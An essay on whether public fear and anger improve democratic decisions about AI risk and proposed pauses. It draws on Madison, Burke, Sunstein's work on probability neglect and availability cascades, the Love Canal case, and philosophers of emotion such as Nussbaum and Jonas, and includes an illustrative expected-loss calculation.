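# Public emotion and the quality of democratic decisions on AI risk and pauses

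## The question and how to judge a democratic decision

Citizens bring strong feelings about artificial intelligence (AI) into politics, and people disagree about whether those feelings help democracies decide well. On 2 December 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called AI a national emergency on the floor of the United States Senate. He demanded a pause on advanced systems and a permanent ban on "superintelligence", roughly AI that far exceeds human ability. He acknowledged that the fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). The speech came less than three months after an alarm in Congress that Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced to insiders at the AI company Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian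 think tank, answered Sanders in *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* that a false alarm now could weaken the response to a real emergency later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between the two. He wants a law to slow the leading companies but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

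Judging whether emotion makes such decisions better or worse requires a standard for a good decision that can be applied before anyone knows which side is right about AI.

### Fear, anger, dread and hope

Many psychologists hold that an emotion depends on an appraisal, a person's quick judgement of a situation. Two people who face the same threat can feel different things because they disagree about who caused it and whether anyone can control it. Wagner (2013), in *Fear and Anger in Great Britain*, tested this on the financial crisis, using a survey that followed British voters from 2005 to 2010. Voters who held someone responsible for the crisis were more likely to feel angry, especially if they blamed the national government or, to a lesser extent, the European Union. Wagner attributes this to voters' belief that these bodies should answer to them. On this account, people feel fear when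 they see a threat but no one to blame for it. Anger, but not fear, led former Labour voters to reconsider their vote in 2010.

AI gives people grounds for both fear and anger. Picturing a machine that nobody understands involves the appraisal that goes with fear, while picturing executives racing ahead as Congress looks on involves the one that goes with anger.

Fear and anger also distort judgements of risk in opposite directions. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and made cautious choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Lerner and colleagues found the same pattern in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a study of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear also increased people's plans to take precautions, while anger reduced them.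 So people who demand a pause out of fear and people who demand one out of anger may want the same law but hold quite different views of the danger, a difference hidden by terms like "public alarm" or "panic".

Risk researchers use the narrower word "dread" for the reaction to hazards that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on people without their consent. Talk of human extinction is more likely to provoke dread than talk of job losses. Dread can in turn lead to probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is.

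On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hope combines a desire for an outcome with a belief that it is possible. People can hope for benefits from AI itself, such as new medicines, or for political outcomes, such as action by Congress. Political hope matters for whether frightened people act. In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) argues that anxiety about AI ends in paralysis unless someone channels it into coordinated action. This is an analyst's judgement, unsupported by measurement.

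Emotion is harder to measure than polls make it look. In *Politics embodied*, Vik, Galvez-Pol and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to choose a political issue for each of five emotions, rate how strongly they felt the emotion, and colour in where they felt it on an outline of a body. The size and strength of the coloured areas predicted how much people took part in politics, but their ratings of intensity did not. This is a correlation, but it is a reason to be cautious about using a survey answer such as "very worried" to predict what people will do.

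### Pauses, bans and the systems they would cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A pause, or moratorium, temporarily halts an activity, usually training models above a stated level or building the data centres that run them. A ban has no end date. Sanders's bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would make companies pause work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and would ban anyone from building superintelligence.

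The position of that second line depends on how superintelligence is defined, and definitions differ widely. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, defines it as any AI that "matches or exceeds human intelligence". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reserves the word for self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually all domains. A law using the first definition would cover systems that a law using the second would not. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a practical problem, which is that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so a regulator would have to decide when improvement across many abilities becomes too much.

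Opinion on these measures differs from salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. The 64% who think AI is moving too fast may still vote based on food prices. A better sign of salience is how AI ranks against other risks. *ИИ-фобии как политический ресурс* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Эксперт, reports that in October 2026 AI overtook climate change for the first time in an annual global risk report by the insurer AXA and the pollster Ipsos. Mobilisation is when people act on their opinions by protesting, calling legislators or voting.

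### Five questions for a decision under uncertainty

Nobody yet knows whether the gravest danger from AI is real. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, and Amodei has spoken of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly". These are personal judgements, because there is no series of similar events on which to base an estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collects the judgements of 272 experts, warns that the participants specialise in AI risk but have no record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such studies may worry more than their colleagues. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, 77% agreed that catastrophic risks deserve serious attention, yet 63% did not know the term "instrumental convergence",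 the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. The paper infers that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read that literature, which would produce the same correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism.

The outcome is therefore a poor basis for judging a decision. A legislature may decide well on what it knows and still pause a technology that later proves safe, or it may ignore a warning and be lucky that the warning was false. Five questions help judge a decision without waiting for the outcome. Did attention go to a serious risk? Did the measure fit that risk? Did dissenters, and the people who would bear the burden, get a hearing? Can the government revise the decision? Whose interests prevailed?

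A risk is serious if the harm would be large and the evidence available at the time made it plausible. Much of the current disagreement is about track records. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, trusts the worried experts because they foresaw the technology's growth. For example, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks on their own. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, points out that in 2019 OpenAI researchers, including Amodei, thought the weak GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable". Neither record settles whether the risk is serious, because foreseeing what models can do is a different skill from foreseeing that they will do harm, and a false alarm about a weak model is poor evidence about a strong one. Sharp's argument is stronger when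 it cites specific obstacles, such as the requirement that several people consent to a nuclear launch, because engineers and officials can check those.

A democracy can choose the wrong remedy for a serious risk. A measure fits if it acts on the cause of the danger, can be enforced, and no less burdensome measure would work as well. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that opened a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development, defends the halt as a way to give a slow Congress time to write good law. Amodei's narrower outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. From the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why anyone should panic when existing laws would be enough. That is an empirical claim that has to be checked statute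 by statute.

The costs of a pause are easy to overlook because many of them are things that never happen. Cato stresses this opportunity cost, arguing that a rule that removes the worst cases may remove the best ones too. Townhall claims that Sanders would trade a hypothetical disaster for a real recession, but its evidence is that he did not deny that a moratorium on data centres could cause one, and such a moratorium is a different measure from a pause on advanced models. A hearing also requires each side to answer the other's reasons, and at times neither does. Sharp says of the alarmed that "some people are just crazy". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders replied to the charge of alarmism by saying that his critics ask the public to trust the honesty of billionaires, though many of those critics do not base their case on that.

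Being able to revise a decision matters more when less is known. Cato quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark that nothing is as permanent as a temporary emergency. The worry is fair, because a pause that lasts "until rules exist" would never end if legislators never agreed on the rules. An expiry date or a stated condition for lifting the pause would address this. But inaction can also be irreversible, because nobody could undo an escape of AI from human control. A government can lift a mistaken pause, though years would be lost.

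The last question is who gained from the decision, who lost, and whether legislators would have chosen the same measure without the people who profited from it. Wimbish and Dayen suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are spending investment quickly. On the other side, Sanders points to the industry's campaign contributions and lobbying. A self-interested warning can still be true, so the answer does not settle the first question.

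### A worked example with invented numbers

Public pressure can lead legislators to ignore fewer real dangers but act on more false warnings. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates about AI. Suppose that one warning in ten is real, that ignoring a real danger causes a loss of 100 units, and that a pause causes a loss of *c* units whether the warning was real or false. Suppose also that public pressure raises the share of real warnings legislators act on from 20% to 80%, and the share of false ones from 5% to 60%.

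In a hypothetical set of 1,000 warnings, 100 are real and 900 are false. Each ignored danger causes a loss of 100, and each pause causes a loss of *c*. Calm legislators pause for 20 real warnings and 45 false ones, 65 in all, and ignore 80 real dangers, so their expected loss per warning is 8 + 0.065*c*. Legislators under pressure pause for 80 real warnings and 540 false ones, 620 in all, and ignore 20 real dangers, so their expected loss per warning is 2 + 0.62*c*.

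| Cost of a pause (*c*) | Loss without pressure | Loss with pressure | Loss with more discerning pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 10.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 14.4 | 7.2 |

Pressure helps when a pause costs less than about 10.8% of the loss it could prevent and hurts when it costs more, so the two lines cross near *c* = 10.8. The threshold equals the share of added pauses that stop a real danger. Pressure adds 555 pauses, and 60 of them, or 10.8%, do so.

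Whether pressure helps depends on how much more it raises action on real warnings than on false ones, as well as on the cost of a pause. In this example the difference is small, since pressure raises action on real warnings by 60 percentage points and on false ones by 55. Pressure that raised both equally would break even at *c* = 10, almost the same cost. In the last column of the table, the public is just as insistent about real dangers, but legislators act on only 20% of false warnings. The loss is then 2 + 0.26*c*, and pressure helps until a pause costs about 30.8. Anything that makes the public better at sorting warnings, such as good information or trusted experts, can therefore matter more than whether the public is calm.

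The same arithmetic shows where Sanders and his critics disagree. His "safe than sorry" argument is about the size of the loss. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, pressure is worthwhile for any pause whose burden is less than about 1,080. A critic can reply that far fewer than one in ten warnings of this kind are real. If only one in a thousand is, the break-even point falls back to about 10.9, because the rarity of real warnings cancels the effect of the hundredfold larger loss.

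The example leaves out several things, above all the possibility that a pause fails. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) reports an objection of this sort from Amodei, who argued in September that any pause must be "limited" lest Chinese models gain an advantage. If rivals carry on and half of all pauses on real dangers prevent nothing, the break-even cost drops by half, to 5.4. The example also treats each warning as separate, while Cato fears that false alarms now will lead people to ignore later warnings. It omits options between a full pause and no action, such as audits and waiting periods. Finally, it adds up gains and losses as if one person bore them all, when the worker who loses a job to a pause and the family that the pause protects may be different people.

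## Arguments for keeping public passion in check

Public pressure makes legislators act on false warnings as well as real ones, and many political writers have concluded that a good constitution keeps some distance between what people feel and what the government does. They disagree about its purpose. Plato and James Madison wanted protection from passion itself, and Edmund Burke wanted protection from decisions made before discussion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants protection from specific mistakes about probability that strong feeling encourages.

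### Plato and Madison

Plato gave the oldest version of the argument in the *Republic*. He argued that the soul has a reasoning part, a spirited part and an appetitive part, and that a person lives well only when reason rules the other two. He thought a city has the same three parts and that most of its people follow appetite, so it does well only if the few who have knowledge govern. The usual reply is that nobody has found a reliable way to pick out those few or hold them accountable for their mistakes. Publius, generally thought to be James Madison, largely accepted this reply in *The Federalist 49*, part of a series published in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution. He wrote that a nation of philosophers is as unlikely as the philosopher kings Plato wished for.

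Madison was answering Thomas Jefferson's proposal to call a popular convention whenever two of the three branches of government agreed, by two-thirds votes, that the constitution needed changing or had been breached. Madison accepted that the people are the only legitimate source of power and should be able to settle such questions on great occasions, but he opposed asking them to do so often. He argued that legislators, being numerous and having friends and relatives all over the country, would win many of the seats and judge their own case. Even if they did not, voters would divide by party and by attachment to famous men. Passion would therefore decide the dispute, whereas Madison thought "the reason of the public alone" ought to control the government.

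That conclusion is narrower than it sounds out of context, because it concerns constitutional disputes and has more to do with partisanship than with fear. Madison also thought emotion had helped Americans write their existing constitutions. Danger had suppressed the passions that divide people, and Americans had shared confidence in their leaders and anger at the old government. He worried that calmer times would bring faction back. If he was right, a shared fear can help people agree on sound institutions.

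Madison's case for a senate in *Federalist, no. 63* comes closer to the present question. He held that the "cool and deliberate sense of the community" ought to prevail in a free government and eventually does. But people may sometimes demand measures they will later regret, because of "some irregular passion" or because "interested men" have misled them. He gave the example of Athens, where citizens decreed hemlock for a man one day and statues of him the next. He concluded that the constitution needs a senate, a small body whose members serve long terms, to hold up such measures until people have thought again.

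The argument assumes that people correct themselves if they have time, but Madison himself gave a reason to doubt this. He wrote that passion spreads less easily across a large country, but that people there may also believe falsehoods spread by self-interested men for longer, in which case delay would protect the falsehoods too. He also granted that representatives may betray the people, and his safeguard was to require two chambers to agree. Since 1913 voters have elected senators directly, which removed part of the distance he intended between voters and the Senate.

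### Burke on the representative's judgement

Burke made a different argument in 1774, after Bristol elected him to Parliament. The city's other member had told voters that their instructions should bind a representative. In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke replied that the voters' will ought to win if government were a matter of will, but that legislation is a matter of reason, which requires people to hear the arguments before they decide. A member under instructions would vote for a conclusion reached before the debate, by people who might live three hundred miles away. Burke concluded that a representative owes voters his judgement as well as his effort. He added that Parliament serves the whole nation, so a member should not carry out a "hasty opinion" of his own town against the good of everyone else.

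Burke's argument against voters instructing their representatives applies as much to calm instructions as to angry ones. It requires that members really deliberate and that voters can remove those who judge badly. The editor of a modern edition of Burke's speech finds it easy to believe that Burke was right on the issues where he defied his Bristol constituents. But by 1780 he had caused so much discontent that he could not win there again, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, which he kept until he retired in 1794. Burke escaped pressure from voters by depending on a nobleman. The modern counterpart is a legislator who resists public alarm about AI in the name of judgement while relying on the industry's campaign money.

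### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that strong emotions, hope as well as dread, lead people to neglect probability. This turns the old suspicion of passion into a claim that psychologists can test. His clearest evidence is an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001 as *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants imagined taking part in a study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock or, in a second version, a $20 penalty. They stated the most they would pay to avoid the study, and the medians were as follows.

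| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid a $20 penalty | To avoid an electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

As the chance rose from 1% to 99%, the payment to avoid the penalty rose eighteenfold, while the payment to avoid the shock rose by less than half. When the outcome was almost certain, people would pay less to avoid the shock than the penalty, which suggests that they considered the shock less bad. When it was unlikely, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock. People could apparently make sense of a single probability, since each person saw only one and the answers about the penalty still followed the odds closely. A more serious limit is that nobody paid real money.

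Sunstein ran his own test with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, which was one in a million for some and one in 100,000 for others. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. The tenfold greater risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194 with the plain description, and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The smaller proportional rise with the gruesome description fits his thesis that strong emotion makes people neglect probability, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Even the students who read the plain description offered less than three times as much to eliminate a risk ten times as great, so some of the neglect comes from difficulty with small numbers and has little to do with emotion.

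Stronger support comes from studies that compared people's reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which outrages them, with their reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that does not. Outrage affected people's reactions nearly as much as a 4,000-fold difference in actual risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced the effect of outrage, but it still matched that of a 2,000-fold difference.

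Sunstein argues that if strong feeling leads citizens to neglect probability, and government turns their fear straight into law, government will neglect probability too. It will spend heavily on remote dangers and leave more likely ones alone. He concludes that a deliberative democracy needs institutions with "a degree of immunity from short-term public alarm".

Sunstein also sets out much of the case against keeping public passion in check. People treat many risks as if they were zero, and Sunstein observes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that a vivid picture of disaster can get them to take precautions they would otherwise neglect. Fear is itself a harm, so a government may have good reason to reduce a small risk if doing so relieves enough fear. Another objection comes from affective intelligence theory, which holds that anxiety makes citizens drop their habits and look for information before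 they judge.

### Availability cascades and Love Canal

Probability neglect concerns one person's reaction. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how millions of people can come to share the same reaction. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Two social processes feed this habit. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt the belief that others seem to hold, which is reasonable for each of them. In a reputational cascade, people endorse the belief, whatever they privately think, because they want approval or fear blame. Each endorsement brings the danger more easily to mind, so the next person finds it more plausible, and dissent becomes harder. Some campaigners, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", set out to start this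 process. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, called the theory the most important idea he had met in twenty years. The theory is useful to anyone who regards alarm about AI as panic.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal there with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the school board for one dollar. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were built afterwards. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed. State officials identified the canal as a major source of an insecticide in Lake Ontario fish, and the local press began to report residents' fears. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump, but the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged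 that these posed no threat.

The cascade was partly informational. In June 1978 the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, and she began going door to door with a petition. Neighbours who missed the meetings heard about them from those who had gone. The health department cited reassuring studies but did not explain the figures, so the figures meant nothing to residents.

Reputational pressure began when officials had to respond. In August 1978 the state health commissioner declared an emergency and sought to move pregnant women and children under two, and everyone else asked why their own health mattered less. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents were screaming that he was a murderer. He agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency. Within days, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to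 warn that officials had overstated the danger, but anyone who urged caution risked being accused of joining a cover-up.

In 1980 a study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents leaked to the press before the EPA could have it reviewed, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page in May. That month residents took two EPA officials hostage, and a day later President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. By the end of the year, Congress had passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion for cleaning up waste sites. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

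Other scientists later discredited the chromosome study. In 1982 the EPA reported on 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and found no evidence of contamination. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that the same money could have saved many more lives elsewhere, since poor diet and lack of exercise killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

The Love Canal story shows in detail how pressure built up, but it is weaker evidence that the pressure produced bad law. The EPA was already drafting a law on abandoned waste before the publicity of 1978, so officials took the problem seriously before the public was alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein say only that it was unproven, as of 1999, that the site had ever posed a significant risk. They chose cases in which alarm had outrun the evidence, so the cases can't show how often cascades mislead. They even joke that their vivid example exploits the reader's reliance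 on the availability heuristic. They grant that such campaigns often do good by overcoming "public torpor", and they count the struggle for black civil rights among the movements that spread this way. Their theory explains how a belief spreads but leaves open whether it is true.

### Errors of fact or conflicts of value

Sunstein's critics object most to his step from psychology to politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, reviewed his book *Laws of Fear*, which recommends that legislators delegate decisions about risk to politically insulated experts. Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, distinguishes three models of how people perceive risk, which Huang's response to him lists as the rational weigher, the irrational weigher and the cultural evaluator. Rational weighers compare costs and benefits, and emotion plays no part in how they perceive a risk. Irrational weighers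 try to do the same, but bias and feeling distort the comparison. Kahan (2005), in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, places Sunstein's account under the second model.

Kahan and his co-authors argue that people are cultural evaluators, who judge a danger partly by what taking it seriously would mean for the kind of society they want. People who prize free enterprise tend to doubt environmental dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on business, and people who resent inequality tend to believe in those dangers for the same reason. On this view, conflicts about risk are often conflicts about how to live, which Sunstein mistakes for errors of fact. *Fear of Democracy* concludes that experts who settle these conflicts by cost-benefit analysis detach the law from "popular understandings of the ideal society". *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic 2006) adds that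 worldviews also shape experts' assessments. Insulating experts' decisions from the public would then replace the public's values with the experts' values.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that culture is one source of people's mistakes. People learn what to fear from those around them, so groups fear different things, and a group can be wrong. He argued that officials must respect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan quotes that line in *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, a look back at the dispute, and acknowledges that Sunstein's view became orthodox in decision science.

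The dispute is hardest to settle when a belief is both false and rooted in someone's values. Sunstein is right that the belief's origin does not make it true, but Kahan is also right that correcting it may not end the disagreement. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance has made a mistake whatever their values. But a smoker who refuses to accept a far smaller risk from a chemical company's waste may understand both risks correctly and object to bearing, without consent, a danger from which others profit. Sunstein agrees that people can reasonably care how a risk is distributed and whether it brings special suffering, but he doubts that such concerns explain most of the disagreement between the public and experts. Researchers can test this by giving people the probabilities and seeing whether their demands change.

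Kahan and his co-authors also say the best defence of Sunstein's programme is that technical analysis hides the cultural stakes, which may spare a country a bitter and illiberal fight over whose way of life the law endorses. They admit that it is hard to design procedures that respond to the public and remain rational.

### The remedies and how they work

Second chambers and waiting periods rest on the assumption that passion fades sooner than good reasons do. Delay gives people time to learn more and opponents time to organise, and a campaign may lose momentum. Sunstein cites evidence, for another purpose, that casts doubt on this assumption. The share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as memories fade, although the ground is no safer. Fear of waste dumps lasted much longer. In a 1987 EPA study, Americans ranked hazardous waste sites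 first among environmental problems, nine years after Love Canal became national news. Delay is more useful when officials expect to learn something in the meantime, such as a test result.

Expert agencies separate officials from the people who could punish them. An official whose job is secure can say that a danger is small, which weakens a reputational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein propose insulating civil servants better and creating a public scientific database. The database would weaken the informational cascade by letting people check claims without relying on their neighbours. Independence was not enough at Love Canal. The panel Carey appointed in 1980 to review the science endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but it had neither the power to decide nor the residents' trust, and it had no noticeable influence on what followed. Experts can also be biased or wrong, as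 Sunstein concedes, and the industry an agency oversees may have more access to it than the public does.

Cost-benefit review forces an agency to write down how likely a harm is, how many people face it and what prevention would cost. American courts have sometimes demanded similar estimates. In 1980 the Supreme Court required the workplace safety regulator to show a significant risk before it acted, and suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of cancer would not qualify while one in a thousand might. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down an EPA ban on asbestos products. By the agency's figures, banning asbestos pipe would have saved three lives over thirteen years at a cost of $128 million to $277 million.

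Such accounting can also reveal harm caused by the precaution itself. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, the government tightened airport security at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein point out that more expensive and slower air travel may have led some passengers to drive instead, which is more dangerous. The objection in *Fear of Democracy* applies fully here, because adding up costs and benefits leaves no obvious place for consent or for people's idea of a good society.

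A government can also bind itself in advance. The political theorist Jon Elster modelled this on the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. People who foresee a lapse in their judgment can rule out some options while they are still clear-headed, and a country can do the same through a constitution or a rule that requires more than a bare majority. Critics object that such rules let past generations govern the present one. Stephen Holmes, another political theorist, replied that they also make self-government possible, since a majority could hardly form or act on a view without settled rules for elections and debate.

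Elster later doubted his own analogy, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as future majorities or rival groups. Madison's recollection raises a second doubt, since the Americans who wrote their constitutions did so amid danger, enthusiasm and anger, unlike the calm Ulysses of the model. Unlike the other remedies, however, binding in advance can restrain complacency as well as panic. A legislature could decide before any accident what evidence would start a pause on advanced AI and what evidence would end it. This would make it harder for frightened voters to prolong a pause and for lobbyists to prevent one.

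### A danger with no agreed probability

Sunstein's examples mostly concern dangers that officials could measure, as the EPA could by testing the soil at Love Canal. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) states the underlying premise that most disastrous events are very unlikely, so people who neglect probability overreact. Nobody can confirm that premise for advanced AI, and the chances that Hinton and Amodei give are far from tiny. In the shock experiment, people would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and only $3 more to avoid a near-certain one. A public that reacts to AI in the same way might demand too much protection if disaster is unlikely and too little if it is likely.

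Sunstein makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. He writes that people might then do well to focus on the worst case and follow the maximin principle, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This exception gives supporters of a pause only limited help. If a Chinese company pulled ahead during a pause, as Amodei fears, and then built a system that escaped human control, pausing and continuing would have the same worst outcome, and the principle would give no reason to prefer either. Applied strictly, it would also count against any technology for which someone can imagine a route to catastrophe, however far-fetched.

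Officials who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on a range, and Sunstein thinks that even a range constrains the analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disaster would cost 100 units, that its probability lies between one in 1,000 and one in ten, and that some measure would prevent it entirely. The measure is then worth between 0.1 and 10 units. Every estimate in the range justifies it if it costs less than 0.1, and none does if it costs more than 10. Between those costs, the answer depends on the disputed probability. Cost-benefit review could therefore approve a cheap reporting rule without agreement on the probability of an AI disaster, but it could not determine whether a costly pause is justified.

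Cascades are also harder to diagnose while they are happening. Kuran and Sunstein could judge the alarm at Love Canal excessive because they wrote after years of further studies. People in the middle of an alarm about an unprecedented danger can examine only how the belief is spreading, by asking whether those who repeat a warning have independent grounds for it and whether dissenters are punished. The same questions apply to reassurances from the staff of an AI company or an expert agency, since Kuran and Sunstein note that cascades can form within small groups.

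Kahan's objection is stronger when fewer facts are established. Sunstein would let officials overrule the public on errors of fact, but officials can identify few such errors about a danger that nobody has yet seen. They can still identify some, such as a false belief about which systems a bill would cover. But experts have no special authority to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for new medicines, or whose consent to require. Burke's argument is stronger than Sunstein's here, because legislators can hear the arguments before deciding even if nobody agrees on the probability of catastrophe, though they must be willing to listen to more than one side.

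## Arguments for emotion as part of good judgement

A tradition going back to Aristotle holds that an emotion contains a judgement. Someone who is afraid takes something to be dangerous, and someone who is angry takes something to be a wrong. Such judgements can be apt or inapt, much as beliefs can be true or false. Madison and Sunstein, by contrast, treat strong feeling as something separate from judgement that disturbs it, so they want institutions that limit its influence. If emotions contain judgements, legislators have to ask whether the public's alarm fits the danger, and cannot discount people merely for being alarmed.

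### Fear as a judgement about danger

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines fear as a pain that comes from picturing a destructive evil in the near future. Aristotle observed that fear "sets us thinking what can be done". He argued that nobody does this when things are hopeless, so a frightened person must still have some faint expectation of escape. If he was right, people who hear that an AI catastrophe is likely but preventable will start to consider remedies, while people who hear that it is certain will give up.

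Aristotle observed in the *Rhetoric* that people at sea may feel confident either because they have never met bad weather or because they have learned to cope with it. Similarly, a public that feels no alarm about a new technology may be experienced or merely ignorant, and its calm alone does not show which.

Aristotle's remark about thinking comes from a handbook for speakers, however, and he goes straight on to explain how an orator can frighten an audience. Thinking about what can be done is also different from thinking well. In the *Politics* he describes tyrants who fear losing power and carefully work out how to stop their subjects trusting one another. Fear gives people a reason to deliberate, but they still deliberate in pursuit of their own aims.

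Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, has done the most to revive the view that emotions are judgements. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) she argued that they are judgements about things a person cannot fully control and regards as important to living well. But she is also a leading critic of fear. In *The Monarchy of Fear* (2018), which she began after Donald Trump's election in 2016, she argued that fear makes anger, disgust and envy more dangerous, for example by leading people to look for scapegoats. She told Fitch, in *Really Useful Vigilance*, that fear is appropriate when something worth loving is under threat, but that it tends to "gallop ahead of the evidence and paint the future in black". She said this was true of her own fear on election night.

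The two positions are consistent, since an emotion can suit the situation and still be too strong. Nussbaum concedes, according to Truthdig's *Fear and Our Political World*, that fear can lead to wise precautions if it has been "filtered by careful and extended public deliberation". Her main remedy for exaggerated fear is historical perspective, so she has her law students study the McCarthy era to compare it with the present. This remedy is weaker for AI, which has no close precedents to compare it with.

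Emotion can contribute to judgement even if people must check it against the evidence. It can draw attention to a danger, and people rarely investigate a danger that worries nobody. It can also help them judge how much a loss would matter, and to whom, which they cannot learn from evidence about probabilities alone.

### Feeling in public deliberation

The political theorist Sharon Krause developed the second answer in *Civil Passions* (2008). She criticised the influential theorists of public reasoning John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas for leaving unclear why anyone would act on the result of deliberation. Following David Hume, she argued that deciding anything requires caring about something, so a citizen without feelings could list considerations but never weigh them. On her account, impartiality is a way of feeling in which a citizen takes in, through sympathy, the concerns of everyone the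 decision affects and tests her own response against theirs.

Krause acknowledged that people sympathize most easily with those who are nearby or similar to them. She therefore thought that sympathy needs equal rights and open argument, so that people who are easy to overlook can make their feelings known. By her standard, a supporter of a pause would have to take seriously the patient who hopes that AI will find a treatment, and an opponent would have to take seriously the parent who fears for her children. Even if its supporters are sincere, a campaign that invites people to feel only one of these does not meet that standard.

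Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher of technology, applied a similar view to risk in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018). She argued that sympathy, indignation and fear help people notice what cost-benefit analysis leaves out, such as whether those exposed to a risk consented to it. She rejected both the technocratic habit of dismissing the public's emotions and the populist habit of treating them as decisive. In her view, officials should ask people what they feel and why, and then discuss the reasons.

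At Love Canal this procedure would have separated two complaints. Residents feared that the chemicals were making them ill, and the later studies gave this fear little support. They were also angry that the state offered to move some families but not others living beside the same dump, a complaint that soil tests could not have settled. Officials who discuss people's feelings with them may still have to decide against them, though, and Roeser offers no rule for when they may do so.

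### Jonas and the priority of the bad prognosis

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave fear a central role in judgement. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that technology had given people power over the whole future of humanity but that their foresight had not kept up. He proposed a "heuristics of fear", a method of finding out what people value by imagining its loss. He thought this works because people recognise an evil more easily than a good.

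Jonas derived two duties from this. People must try to picture the distant effects of their technology, and they must then bring themselves to feel an appropriate fear of those effects. The second is a duty because such fear does not arise by itself. Aristotle had noted that people do not fear what is far off, and the victims Jonas had in mind were not yet born.

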